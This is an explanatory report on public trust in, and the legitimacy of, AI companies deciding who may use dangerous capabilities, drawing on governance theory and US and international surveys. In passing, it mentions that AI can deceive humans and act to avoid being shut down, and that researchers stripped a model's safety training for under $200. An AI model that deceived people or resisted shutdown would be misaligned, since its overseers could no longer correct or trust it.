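# Public trust and the legitimacy of AI companies deciding who may use dangerous AI capabilities

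## What access decisions are, and what trust and legitimacy mean

Some AI models can find exploitable flaws in software or assist dangerous work in biology, and their developers decide who may use those abilities in full. An access decision is a choice about which people, organisations or states may use a model or one of its capabilities, and on what conditions. Companies have made such choices since at least 2020, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave only approved users access to its language model GPT-3. Public argument about them grew in 2026, when the developer Anthropic chose the first users of its Claude Mythos model under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Surveys and experiments can show whether people accept a company's authority to decide, but not whether the company ought to have it.

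### Why the developer can decide

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model, copy it or retrain it for another purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described this arrangement as a general method for deploying AI safely. He points out that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer that hosts the model can let people use it without giving them a copy.

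Hosting a model lets its developer build limits on use into the model and the software around it, and set rules about who gets access and for what purpose. In Shevlane's example, a developer does not want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. It can vet users, checking who they are and what they intend before granting access, and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis, without having to remove medicine from the training data. With GPT-3, OpenAI sorted uses into those it generally allowed, those it forbade (such as spam), and those it judged case by case (such as writing social media posts). OpenAI could monitor how customers used the model, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later.

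Publishing the weights ends all of this for every downloaded copy. Toh and Jain (2026) observe in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer can then no longer monitor use, revoke access, withdraw the model or update its safeguards (the filters, refusals and monitoring that limit what ordinary users can get from it). People who download the model may also be able to remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing.

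The reason to use these controls is that some capabilities are dual-use: they serve defence or research and can also cause serious harm. A model that finds a hole in a hospital's network is as useful to an extortionist as to the hospital's own staff. Shevlane argues that a developer cannot solve this by publishing only part of what it knows, because a user who knows enough to do good also knows enough to do harm. Controlling how users interact with a capability is more promising, and other industries already do this. Laboratories that make DNA to order, for example, are expected to screen the orders in case a customer is assembling a weapon. Commercial factors can also play a part, as Shevlane notes they did in OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 on its own servers.

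### From open release to denial by default

In cyber security, differential access means arranging access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Its three approaches are to promote access, manage access, and deny access by default, with each gradually giving way to the next as capabilities become more dangerous.

A developer can decide who may use a model that looks for vulnerabilities in code according to how capable the model is. If it finds little that freely available tools would miss, the developer can promote access by publishing the model outright or subsidising its use in organisations that run important systems. If it finds complex flaws, the developer can manage access, for example by admitting vetted security researchers and the maintainers of widely used open-source software first, and logging what they do. If it gives its users something like the offensive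 power of a state's hackers, the developer can deny access by default and admit a select few. In the most extreme version, only the developer and the government use the model. Other organisations could still benefit, because the operator could attack their systems at their request and tell them what it found.

Even the strictest approach is meant to leave some defenders with an advantage. A blanket refusal would not keep these capabilities from attackers for long, since they may turn to open models slightly behind the best ones, steal weights, or (in the case of intelligence services) build their own. Defenders who had obeyed the rules would then face capabilities they had not been allowed to prepare for. But managed access raises a problem of legitimacy because it favours organisations with the skill to handle a dangerous tool securely. Small businesses and members of the public tend not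 to get access and must hope that other organisations' products will protect them.

### Four choices in one decision

"Who gets access?" runs together several choices that different people could make:

1. Whether to restrict at all. Someone has to judge that the vulnerability-finding model is too dangerous for general release.
2. Which kinds of user qualify. The developer might admit open-source maintainers and banks but not private investigators, or companies from some countries and not others.
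3. Which applicants pass. Someone vets the particular researcher who claims to be testing a client's network.
4. Who hears appeals. A rejected researcher may want a second opinion, from the people who refused the application or from somebody independent of them.

Shevlane compares the regulation of AI access to the sale of alcohol, where governments forbid shops to serve minors. With alcohol, the legislature decides to restrict sales and sets the minimum age, while the shopkeeper only checks that the customer meets it. An AI developer acting alone does both, whether it makes a one-off decision about a single customer or runs an access programme, a standing scheme that gives selected or approved users capabilities it withholds from others.

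In 2024, AI companies had published few procedures for deciding who could use their models. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, called the leading developers' approach "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation". OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, allowed for restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for deciding who was trusted. Meta's chief executive had said that the company would stop open-sourcing its models if a change in their capabilities made this irresponsible, but Meta had not explained how it would judge that. Anthropic had recently added a commitment to access controls and a tiered system, which Kembery and Reed found encouraging. They relied on what companies had published, which supports "opaque" better than "ad hoc", since a company may have had an internal procedure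 that outsiders could not see.

Kembery and Reed proposed that each company adopt a Responsible Access Policy with at least three parts: tests of what a model can do under different styles of access, such as a chat window or permission to retrain it; an assessment of the risks posed by different categories of user; and firm advance commitments about when the company will grant or revoke access for particular groups. The tests inform whether to restrict access, and the risk assessment informs who qualifies. The commitments would constrain later decisions on both. The minimum policy does not include an appeal process. Kembery and Reed do want governments and researchers to be able to audit and contest the policies, but that is of limited help to an applicant the company has rejected.

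Toh and Jain write that, as of September 2026, developers were still sorting their own models into risk levels without independent verification. Toh and Jain would prefer that independent evaluation bodies define the levels of access, which they treat as a separate task from deciding how capable a system may become.

Allowing too much access and allowing too little are both harmful. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) list misuse and the irreversible spread of unsafe models as risks of too much access, and lost uses, delayed safety research and an over-concentration of decision-making power as risks of too little. They doubt that companies will strike the balance well by default, because responsible access may conflict with what a company owes its shareholders.

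### Trust

That doubt concerns trust, the expectation that an actor will decide competently and in good faith. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), an influential paper in management research, ties this expectation to risk. It defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control it. This willingness depends on how the trusting person perceives the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles that person finds acceptable.

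Someone may trust an AI company to build and test a model but not to judge whether a foreign bank is a safe customer, because ability is specific to a domain. It is harder to believe in a company's goodwill when it sells access to the capabilities it is rationing. A company that pursued profit with perfect consistency would still lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who did not approve of that principle.

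Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation. People cooperate with those they distrust when they lack alternatives, or when outside controls would punish a betrayal. A hospital may join an access programme only because it has no alternative, so a long list of participants is poor evidence of trust.

Mayer and colleagues' model describes one individual trusting another inside an organisation. Most people have no such relationship with an AI developer, but some of the model probably still applies. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties before they experience the other side's goodwill. If the same is true of a public that knows AI companies mainly through the news, it should matter a good deal whether a company's actions match its words.

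### Perceived and normative legitimacy

Shevlane himself raises the main objection to structured access, which is that it centralises power in developers, who may decide badly, have a commercial interest in the outcome and lack accountability. He replies that open release does not share out this power either. It lets each user do as they like with the model but gives them no say over what others do with it, and it undermines any later attempt to set common rules. He also doubts that the weak would gain most from open release, since an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss. These arguments have force against open release but are a much weaker defence of companies deciding alone, because on Shevlane's own account developers' power becomes shared only when they operate within a wider framework of governance, such as regulation.

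In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Control of the servers is power in this sense. Authority also requires that the people subject to it believe it is legitimate, and Weber distinguished rational, traditional and charismatic types. A developer's best claim is to the rational type, which rests on law, because it owns the model and may generally choose its customers. People can accept this and still question whether a seller's ordinary rights include deciding whose networks get protected first.

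Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an actor has the right to decide, even when they dislike the result. Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) defined legitimacy as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by a society's norms and beliefs. It distinguished a pragmatic form, which rests on the audience's self-interest, from a moral form, which rests on moral approval, and a cognitive form, in which people take the arrangement for granted. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) dropped "desirable" to avoid confusion with status and reputation. The change is useful for AI companies because people can like a firm's products without thinking it entitled to ration them. The paper also distinguishes passive acceptance from a considered judgement that an organisation is proper. The public may accept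 access decisions only because few people have thought about them.

The more important the interests a decision affects, the stronger the justification it needs to be legitimate. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) treats legitimacy beliefs as what makes people comply with policies that go against their interests, even when they could easily evade them. Refusing a spammer needs very little justification, but refusing a water company a tool that would find the security holes in its systems, while a competitor's customer gets it, needs much more.

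Normative legitimacy is the right to rule itself, judged by reasons rather than opinion. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, note that people who argue over the legitimacy of the World Trade Organization are normally arguing about whether it has the right to rule, not about how many people believe it does. They propose standards for bodies that make rules across borders and cannot be democracies in the way states can. Such a body should not persist in serious injustices. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better, and its conduct should match its declared procedures and goals. It should also justify its more controversial policies in public and let outsiders challenge both the standards it is held to and the choice of who holds it accountable. They point out that accountability alone is not enough,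 since the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions that states create, which they presume illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states. A company that decides on its own initiative has no equivalent consent. The comparison with alternatives may help it, at least for a time. If no public body can yet vet applicants competently, the company has a stronger claim to do so than it will have once a public body can.

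Trust and the two kinds of legitimacy can each occur without the others. A hospital's security chief may trust a developer to choose sensibly but think that a private firm has no right to rank hospitals, in which case there is trust without perceived legitimacy. A small software company may expect the developer to favour its largest customers but accept that a seller may choose its buyers, in which case there is perceived legitimacy without trust. A developer could also publish fair criteria, win the public's trust and acceptance, and secretly admit whoever its investors recommend. People would then still believe in its right to decide after its conduct had undermined that right. Conversely, a public tired of regulators may neither trust nor accept a licensing body that a legislature has properly set up, with clear rules and independent appeals.

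### Three sources of legitimacy

Scharpf traces democratic legitimacy to two sources. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, comes from decisions that respond to the preferences of those they govern. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, comes from decisions that solve common problems effectively. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third source, throughput, which is how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation the process is. Both were writing about the European Union, but one can also ask who had a say in a company's list of approved users, how the company decided on it, and how well it turned out.

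The middle source overlaps with procedural fairness, which includes notice, a hearing, consistent rules, reasons and appeal. It is the source a company can most easily improve on its own, and experiments with private companies' decisions have tested how much it sways people. Good results are harder to demonstrate, because nobody can observe the attacks a developer prevented by refusing access or the flaws that rejected researchers would have found.

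On Scharpf's view, good results would not be enough either, because strong performance on one dimension of legitimacy cannot fully make up for a deficit on another. Unelected experts do hold real power in democracies. Central banks, for example, set interest rates, but they ordinarily do so under legislation that defines their purpose and that elected politicians can change. Even a developer that chooses its users well has no such mandate if it does so on its own initiative.

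## Surveys that measure trust in AI companies

Pollsters rarely ask whether an AI company has the right to decide who may use a dangerous capability. They ask about trust, usually by having respondents rate each institution separately rather than choose between them. AI companies and governments both get low ratings, and which of the two rates lower depends on how the question is worded.

### The Anthropic Public Record

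The largest such survey comes from an AI company, Anthropic. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 people in the United States for the Anthropic Public Record in November and December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the first results in June 2026. Of those surveyed, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% for the federal government, 20% for international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

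AI companies came last, but only five points behind the federal government. In a sample this large, that gap is not due to chance, though it is small compared with the gap between the experts and everyone else. Trust was low in most of the institutions that might decide. The experts were the only exception, and the share of people who trusted them was still short of a majority.

The result for independent experts also needs caution, because they are not an institution with a record that people can hold against them, and the word "independent" is itself favorable. People also seem less eager to give experts power than to trust them. When Anthropic asked which three measures would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, 29% of respondents chose independent watchdogs with real power, compared with 47% for legal liability for companies and 44% for putting safety before growth. The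 43% figure gives some support to Toh and Jain's proposal that independent evaluation bodies should define levels of access, but no respondent was rating an actual body of that kind.

YouGov drew respondents aged 16 and over from its online panel of volunteers. It took 52 samples, one for each state plus the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, aiming for about 1,000 people in most and 500 in six of the smallest. It set quotas in each sample for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. This gives small states enough respondents to report on separately, but the raw sample overrepresents them. New York supplied 1,902 people, less than four times the target for Wyoming, though its population is more than thirty times as large. Anthropic therefore weighted the answers so that the sample matched the US population on state and the four quota characteristics.

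The national margin of error is ±0.6 percentage points. A purely random sample of the same size would have a margin of about ±0.4, and the uneven weights probably explain the difference. Neither figure includes error from relying on volunteers. People who join an online panel may be more comfortable with technology than neighbours of the same age and education, and the weights cannot correct for that. Since frequent users of AI are more trusting, the panel may overstate trust in AI companies.

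Anthropic's report paraphrases the trust question and gives neither its exact wording nor the answer options. Respondents could evidently trust more than one institution, because the five published figures add up to 117%. They may have ticked names on a list or rated each institution on a scale, and the 15% figure for AI companies would mean something different in each case. It doesn't show that the other 85% of Americans distrust AI companies, because a person who left a box unticked may have no opinion, and Anthropic normally keeps people who answered "don't know" or skipped a question in the total.

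Survey respondents who do not express trust in AI companies may not express distrust either. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 1,048 US adults by the polling company Morning Consult. Only 12% agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% endorsed neither statement.

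Anthropic's sponsorship matters because the company belongs to the industry that respondents were rating and decided which results to publish. Ordinary self-interest does not easily explain publishing a result this unflattering. However, Anthropic presents the survey alongside its proposals for mandatory independent safety testing and government authority to block or recall dangerous AI, and low trust in companies and higher trust in independent experts help the case for those proposals. Anthropic's interest in the result is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, especially as YouGov did the fieldwork and other pollsters have also found low trust, but it makes the missing questionnaire a more serious gap.

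In the survey, 71% of respondents wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. Mayer and colleagues' distinction between trust and outside control helps reconcile these results. People who distrust a company have more reason to want another body that can punish it, even if they have little trust in that body. Legal liability, the most popular measure in the survey, is a form of outside control.

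Anthropic asked how heavily the government should be involved in eight areas, and majorities favored more than a minimal role in only two, privacy and child safety. National security, the area that most naturally includes dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, had no such majority, although Democrats and Republicans were only three points apart on it.

### Companies and governments in other polls

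AI companies ranked above government in Laughlin's survey, the reverse of Anthropic's result. Morning Consult asked whether various institutions could be trusted to use AI responsibly, and Laughlin subtracted the share who said no from the share who said yes. AI companies scored −14, state and local government −22 and the federal government −28. Anthropic's survey asked about deciding how AI is developed and used, which is a regulator's job as much as a company's, whereas a question about using AI may bring to mind a government that watches people or automates their benefits claims.

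Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found less confidence in government than in companies. Pew, a non-partisan research organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 from a panel recruited by random sampling. It found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Here too, the two questions concern different tasks. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, "effectively" is mainly about ability, while "responsibly" is more about benevolence and integrity. A respondent could therefore lack confidence in regulators because they seem honest but lacking the ability, and in companies because they seem skilled but greedy.

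Pew had asked the same questions in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to the White House, and the answers by party have changed a good deal since. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
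| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Republicans' and Democrats' confidence in companies moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, so the overall figure did not change. Confidence in government appears to depend heavily on who is governing, and confidence in companies may have become somewhat partisan too as the industry and the administration have become associated with each other. Reputation scores for individual firms show a similar partisan shift. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations, was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. An access decision that pleases the government in power could therefore gain a company support in one party and lose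 it in the other, regardless of the decision's merits.

The Bentley-Gallup survey, which Gallup runs with Bentley University, covers a longer period. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Trust had risen slowly over the two years before that fall, and the 2026 figure is still above those of 2023 and 2024. Trust fell more sharply among people aged 18 to 29, from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Because the question is about businesses in general, respondents may have been thinking of a bank's chatbot or a shop that uses AI to set prices, so the result is weaker evidence about trust in AI developers than it first appears.

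Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone in March, dialling random numbers. Seventy-six per cent thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it, up from 69% in April 2025. Transparency is part of what Schmidt called throughput, so the first result suggests that people object to how companies behave as well as to the effects of their products. But it too is about businesses that use AI, few of which decide who gets access to dangerous capabilities.

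The same Quinnipiac poll also asked a question closer to legitimacy, whether people or organisations that represent the respondent's interests are leading AI development. Five per cent said yes, 47% said no and 46% said they did not know enough to say. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 64% said no and 27% could not say. Among those who knew hardly anything, 29% said no and 69% could not say. Much of the public has therefore not yet reached a judgement about who leads AI, which the first section distinguishes from passive acceptance. The people who feel best informed are the most likely to have reached a negative judgement, though they may have sought out information because they were already worried.

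Quinnipiac returned to the subject in September, after a series of security incidents involving AI agents, with a second poll titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It surveyed 1,202 adults, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Seventy-four per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, and only 3% had a lot. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Claims Journal notes that the day before the results came out, President Trump had announced an agreement under which the industry would police itself, with voluntary third-party assessments in place of new federal rules. Quinnipiac did not ask about that agreement, which is much weaker than the requirement most respondents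 supported.

### People who use AI every day

Anthropic looked separately at "integrated users", who use AI at least once a day for work and at least once a day for personal purposes. They made up about 6% of Americans in late 2025, and 2,717 of them took part in the survey. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did, and were much less inclined to want AI development slowed or stopped. But 74% of them wanted the government involved, compared with 71% of the public overall, and their preferences across the eight policy areas were almost the same as the public's.

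Heavy use may not cause the trust. Integrated users are more often young, male, urban, employed and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds of them say they try new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found a larger gap on a different question in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Eighty per cent of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in the information it gave them, compared with 20% of those who never used it. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, which is plausible, but a survey taken at one time cannot show which comes first. Trusting a chatbot's answers is also very different from trusting its maker to decide who gets a hacking tool.

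A survey conducted independently of AI companies also found that heavy users still want government action. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel. It found that 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. The eight-point difference could be due to chance because the groups are small. Annenberg's "heavy" users are a broader group than Anthropic's integrated users, since they need only have used AI many times in a month.

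Wider use of chatbots has not made the country as a whole more trusting. Pew found that the share of adults who use them rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while confidence in companies did not change. Laughlin's average of net trust in ten AI brands peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026, even as use kept growing. Young adults are the hardest group to reconcile with the idea that familiarity builds trust, because they stand out for their use of AI but, in Gallup's survey, lost trust in businesses' use of it faster than anyone else.

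### Outside the United States

American opinion is a poor guide to the rest of the world. Morning Consult asks people in 28 countries whether they trust ChatGPT to do the right thing, and Laughlin reports net trust, the share who trust it minus the share who do not. Net trust was 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil. It was 18 in the United States, which ranked 21st, and lower in Britain (11), Australia (7) and Canada (3). Over the year to April 2026, net trust rose by about ten points in India and nearly five in Britain, and fell in the United States, Canada and Australia.

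The national scores do not fit well with Laughlin's conclusion that distrust is almost entirely a matter of the rich English-speaking countries. Sweden and the Netherlands scored slightly lower than Britain, and France, Italy, Germany and Japan were within four points of the United States. A divide between much of the rich world and most other countries would describe the figures at least as well, although South Korea, at 47, would be an exception. In Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, people aged 65 and over distrusted ChatGPT on balance, while younger adults did not.

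Access decisions by American companies affect foreign banks, hospitals and governments, but these scores do not show whether people abroad accept those decisions. They measure the reputation of a popular product, and a Nigerian who trusts ChatGPT might still object to a company in San Francisco deciding whether Nigerian banks may use its best tool for finding security flaws. Online polling also misses people without internet access, who are far more numerous in Nigeria and India than in Sweden. The high scores in Nigeria and India probably reflect the views of people who are younger and better connected than the population as a whole.

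### From trust in general to access decisions

None of these surveys asked about deciding who may use a dangerous capability. Anthropic's question comes closest, since decisions about how AI is "used" could include decisions about who uses it. But in the same survey, 64% of respondents worried about job losses, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. Someone who does not trust AI companies to make decisions may be thinking of layoffs, and may be content for a company to refuse an extortionist access.

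People worry about the danger that access decisions are supposed to reduce. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. It is unclear whether fear of misuse would make people grateful that somebody is vetting users or unwilling to leave the vetting to a firm that earns money from each user it admits.

An access decision also involves several choices, but a single trust rating covers them all. A respondent might trust a company with the practical task of checking whether a researcher is genuine, but not with deciding which countries qualify. The strong support for independent safety standards is relevant to who should judge a model too dangerous to release, but it offers little evidence about who should vet applicants or hear their appeals.

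The rating questions measure trust, and people can see a company's authority as legitimate without trusting it. A respondent who answers no to "Do you trust AI companies to make decisions?" may mean that the companies would decide badly or that they shouldn't be the ones deciding. Someone who expects a developer to choose badly but accepts its right to choose would count as distrustful in all of these polls.

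Distrust of "AI companies" need not extend to a particular company. *What does the public think about AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that public opinion on AI is hard to study partly because AI is a varied and shifting concept. A respondent asked about AI companies may be thinking of a chatbot, a social media feed or a famous billionaire. Named companies often get better ratings than AI companies as a group. In Laughlin's figures for March and April 2026, 32% of US adults trusted OpenAI at least somewhat and 23% did not. For Anthropic, which chose the first users of Claude Mythos, the figures were 17% and 9%, and 73% did not know or had no opinion.

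Named executives can get much worse ratings. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports a CNBC and Generation Lab survey in which more than three in four young Americans did not trust Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to act responsibly with AI. About 70% of 18- to 34-year-olds distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. It seems unlikely that so many young people had a settled view of Amodei, because a few months earlier nearly three-quarters of all adults had no view of Anthropic. Age and the events of the summer may explain part of the gap, but people also tend to say they do not trust someone they have barely heard of if they have no easy way to pass on the question.

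People's views about AI are not very stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Opinions about who should get a tool for finding software flaws are probably even less stable, because few people have had any reason to form one. Anthropic's fieldwork also ended before people had much to react to in the access disputes of 2026. Morning Consult and Verasight have since polled people about particular disputes involving Anthropic.

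Lastly, a respondent can give every institution a low trust rating, but somebody has to decide who may use a dangerous model, even if the decision is to let everyone use it. A person who trusts neither companies nor the government may still strongly prefer one to the other. Finding out which one requires a choice question, which makes respondents pick between named decision-makers or policies. Surveys by RAND, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute come closer to this than trust ratings do.

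## Surveys that ask who should be in charge of the most powerful AI

When pollsters make Americans choose who should control powerful AI, companies acting alone tend to be less popular than partnerships, scientific bodies or the government, whichever of these is offered. The size of the gap varies a great deal with the wording. The questions are about developing, operating or testing AI, not vetting the people who want to use it.

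In an early academic survey, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), 2,000 Americans rated their trust in governments, companies and multistakeholder bodies to develop and manage AI in the public's interest. Their trust was low to moderate.

### Whom Americans would trust to operate powerful AI

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, asked respondents for a single choice. They surveyed 2,000 US adults through RAND's American Life Panel in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the adult population on age, gender, race or ethnicity, education, income and household size. They presented the results at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

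One survey asked about the development of increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents saw seven answers in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, and none of the above.

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among respondents who chose a substantive option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues describe support for private firms and for the US government as moderate. The majority for the partnerships excludes everyone who answered "none of the above", so their share of the whole sample is smaller. If three in ten respondents had given that answer, for instance, just over half of the rest would be little more than a third of the whole sample.

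Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people with no opinion, but people who trust nobody on the list, or who trust a body missing from it, would naturally choose it too. The list omitted independent experts, whom respondents to the Anthropic Public Record trusted most. It also omitted non-profit organisations, although an earlier question in the same survey had mentioned one as an example of a responsible overseer. The no-opinion reading has some support. People who thought American leadership in AI was important were more likely to choose any of the other six answers, as one would expect if many who chose "none of the above" had little interest in the subject. The group probably includes both indifferent and distrustful people, but the survey had no separate "don't know" option, so we can't tell how many there are of each.

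The phrase "manage and operate" bears more directly on access than the trust ratings do, because whoever operates a model controls who else can use it. Sargent and colleagues drew up the options with this in mind. Private firms would continue to run their own models under voluntary standards. A public-private partnership might mean that companies, universities and government laboratories run models jointly under shared security rules. A multinational body could keep a register of approved operators and inspect them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. With no oversight, anyone who had the weights and enough computing power could run the model. However, respondents chose between short labels, and few of them can have pictured these arrangements.

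Sargent and colleagues also report the answers as views about who should *oversee* AI, which is a different job from operating it. An airline, for example, operates its aircraft, and a regulator oversees the airline. Someone who wanted the same split for AI could pick only one option, and none expressed that view except perhaps the public-private partnership. This may partly explain why partnerships did well.

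### What goes with each answer

Almost everyone in the RAND survey wanted some supervision. 48% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems 10 out of 10, and 78% rated it 6 or higher. Sargent and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how people's ratings were related to the decision-maker they chose, controlling for sex, generation, household income and views about competition with China.

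The regression compares each answer with "none of the above". For a multinational partnership, the coefficient on the monitoring score is 0.208, so each additional point on that score multiplies the odds of choosing a partnership over "none of the above" by *e* to the power 0.208, or about 1.23. If 20 people who score monitoring at 5 choose a partnership for every 40 who choose "none of the above", about 25 would do so for every 40 among otherwise similar people who score it at 6. For private firms, the coefficient is −0.097, which multiplies the odds by about 0.91, so the same 20 would fall to about 18.

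The same calculation for all six answers gives the multipliers below. An asterisk marks an effect that could easily be due to chance.

| Answer, compared with "none of the above" | Each extra point of importance given to monitoring | Each extra point of importance given to US leadership | Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 1.23 | 1.18 | 0.96* |
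| US government | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Public-private partnership | 1.02* | 1.28 | 1.05* |
| Private firms | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| No oversight necessary | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.00* |
| Foreign government | 0.69 | 1.27 | 1.12* |

Each extra point on the monitoring score raises the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over private firms by about 35% (1.23 divided by 0.91). These increases compound, so a person who scores monitoring at 10 has between four and five times the odds of a similar person who scores it at 5. The people who care most about supervising AI are the least inclined to leave it with companies, though the regression cannot show that one attitude causes the other.

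Concern about China follows a different pattern. It raises the odds of choosing either the US government or private firms, but has no clear effect on support for either partnership. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, found that 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more, and the same share rated the importance of American leadership that highly. People who already worry about China may therefore be more receptive to a company that defends an access decision as a way to keep a dangerous capability from China than to one that defends it as a safety measure.

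Compared with women, men also had about two and a half times the odds of choosing private firms, and of choosing a public-private partnership, over "none of the above". People in households earning $100,000 or more had nearly three times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership as people in households earning under $25,000.

### Companies against governments and scientists

In the autumn of 2025 the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best humans at almost all mental work. Respondents said who should decide whether and how to develop each kind. This is closer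 to asking about perceived legitimacy than a trust rating is. For both kinds, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), about half of adults favoured one of the two types of scientific organisation.

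Technology companies were the top answer among the people who knew least about AI. Bryson Gillette measured knowledge by asking which of 16 things AI can already do, and put the 15% of adults who got seven or fewer right in the low-knowledge group. That group is only about 300 people, so chance could change the order of answers that are close together. Respondents also scored points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and can act to avoid being shut down, and people who know this have more reason to be wary of the companies that build it.

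Like the low scorers, people who were more familiar with AI by other measures were also more open to company involvement. These were daily users of AI, people who work in technology and people who call their own knowledge advanced or expert. Anthropic likewise found that the heaviest users trust AI companies more than the general public does. It would therefore be wrong to attribute support for company control simply to ignorance.

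*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the polling and research group the AI Policy Institute, reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, two months after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos. Sixty-five per cent preferred requiring companies to submit their most advanced models for government safety review before release, and 22% preferred voluntary review. Asked who should set safety standards and check that companies meet them, 62% chose the government and 24% chose the companies. Majorities of both parties preferred required review and government standards. Support for required review was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50%.

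Both questions bear on the first choice in an access decision, whether a model is too dangerous for general release. A third item in the same poll touches on which kinds of user should qualify. Sixty-four per cent of voters supported export controls to limit the sharing of AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them. Policymakers would set these controls, so the result doesn't show that voters would support a company deciding for itself which countries to exclude.

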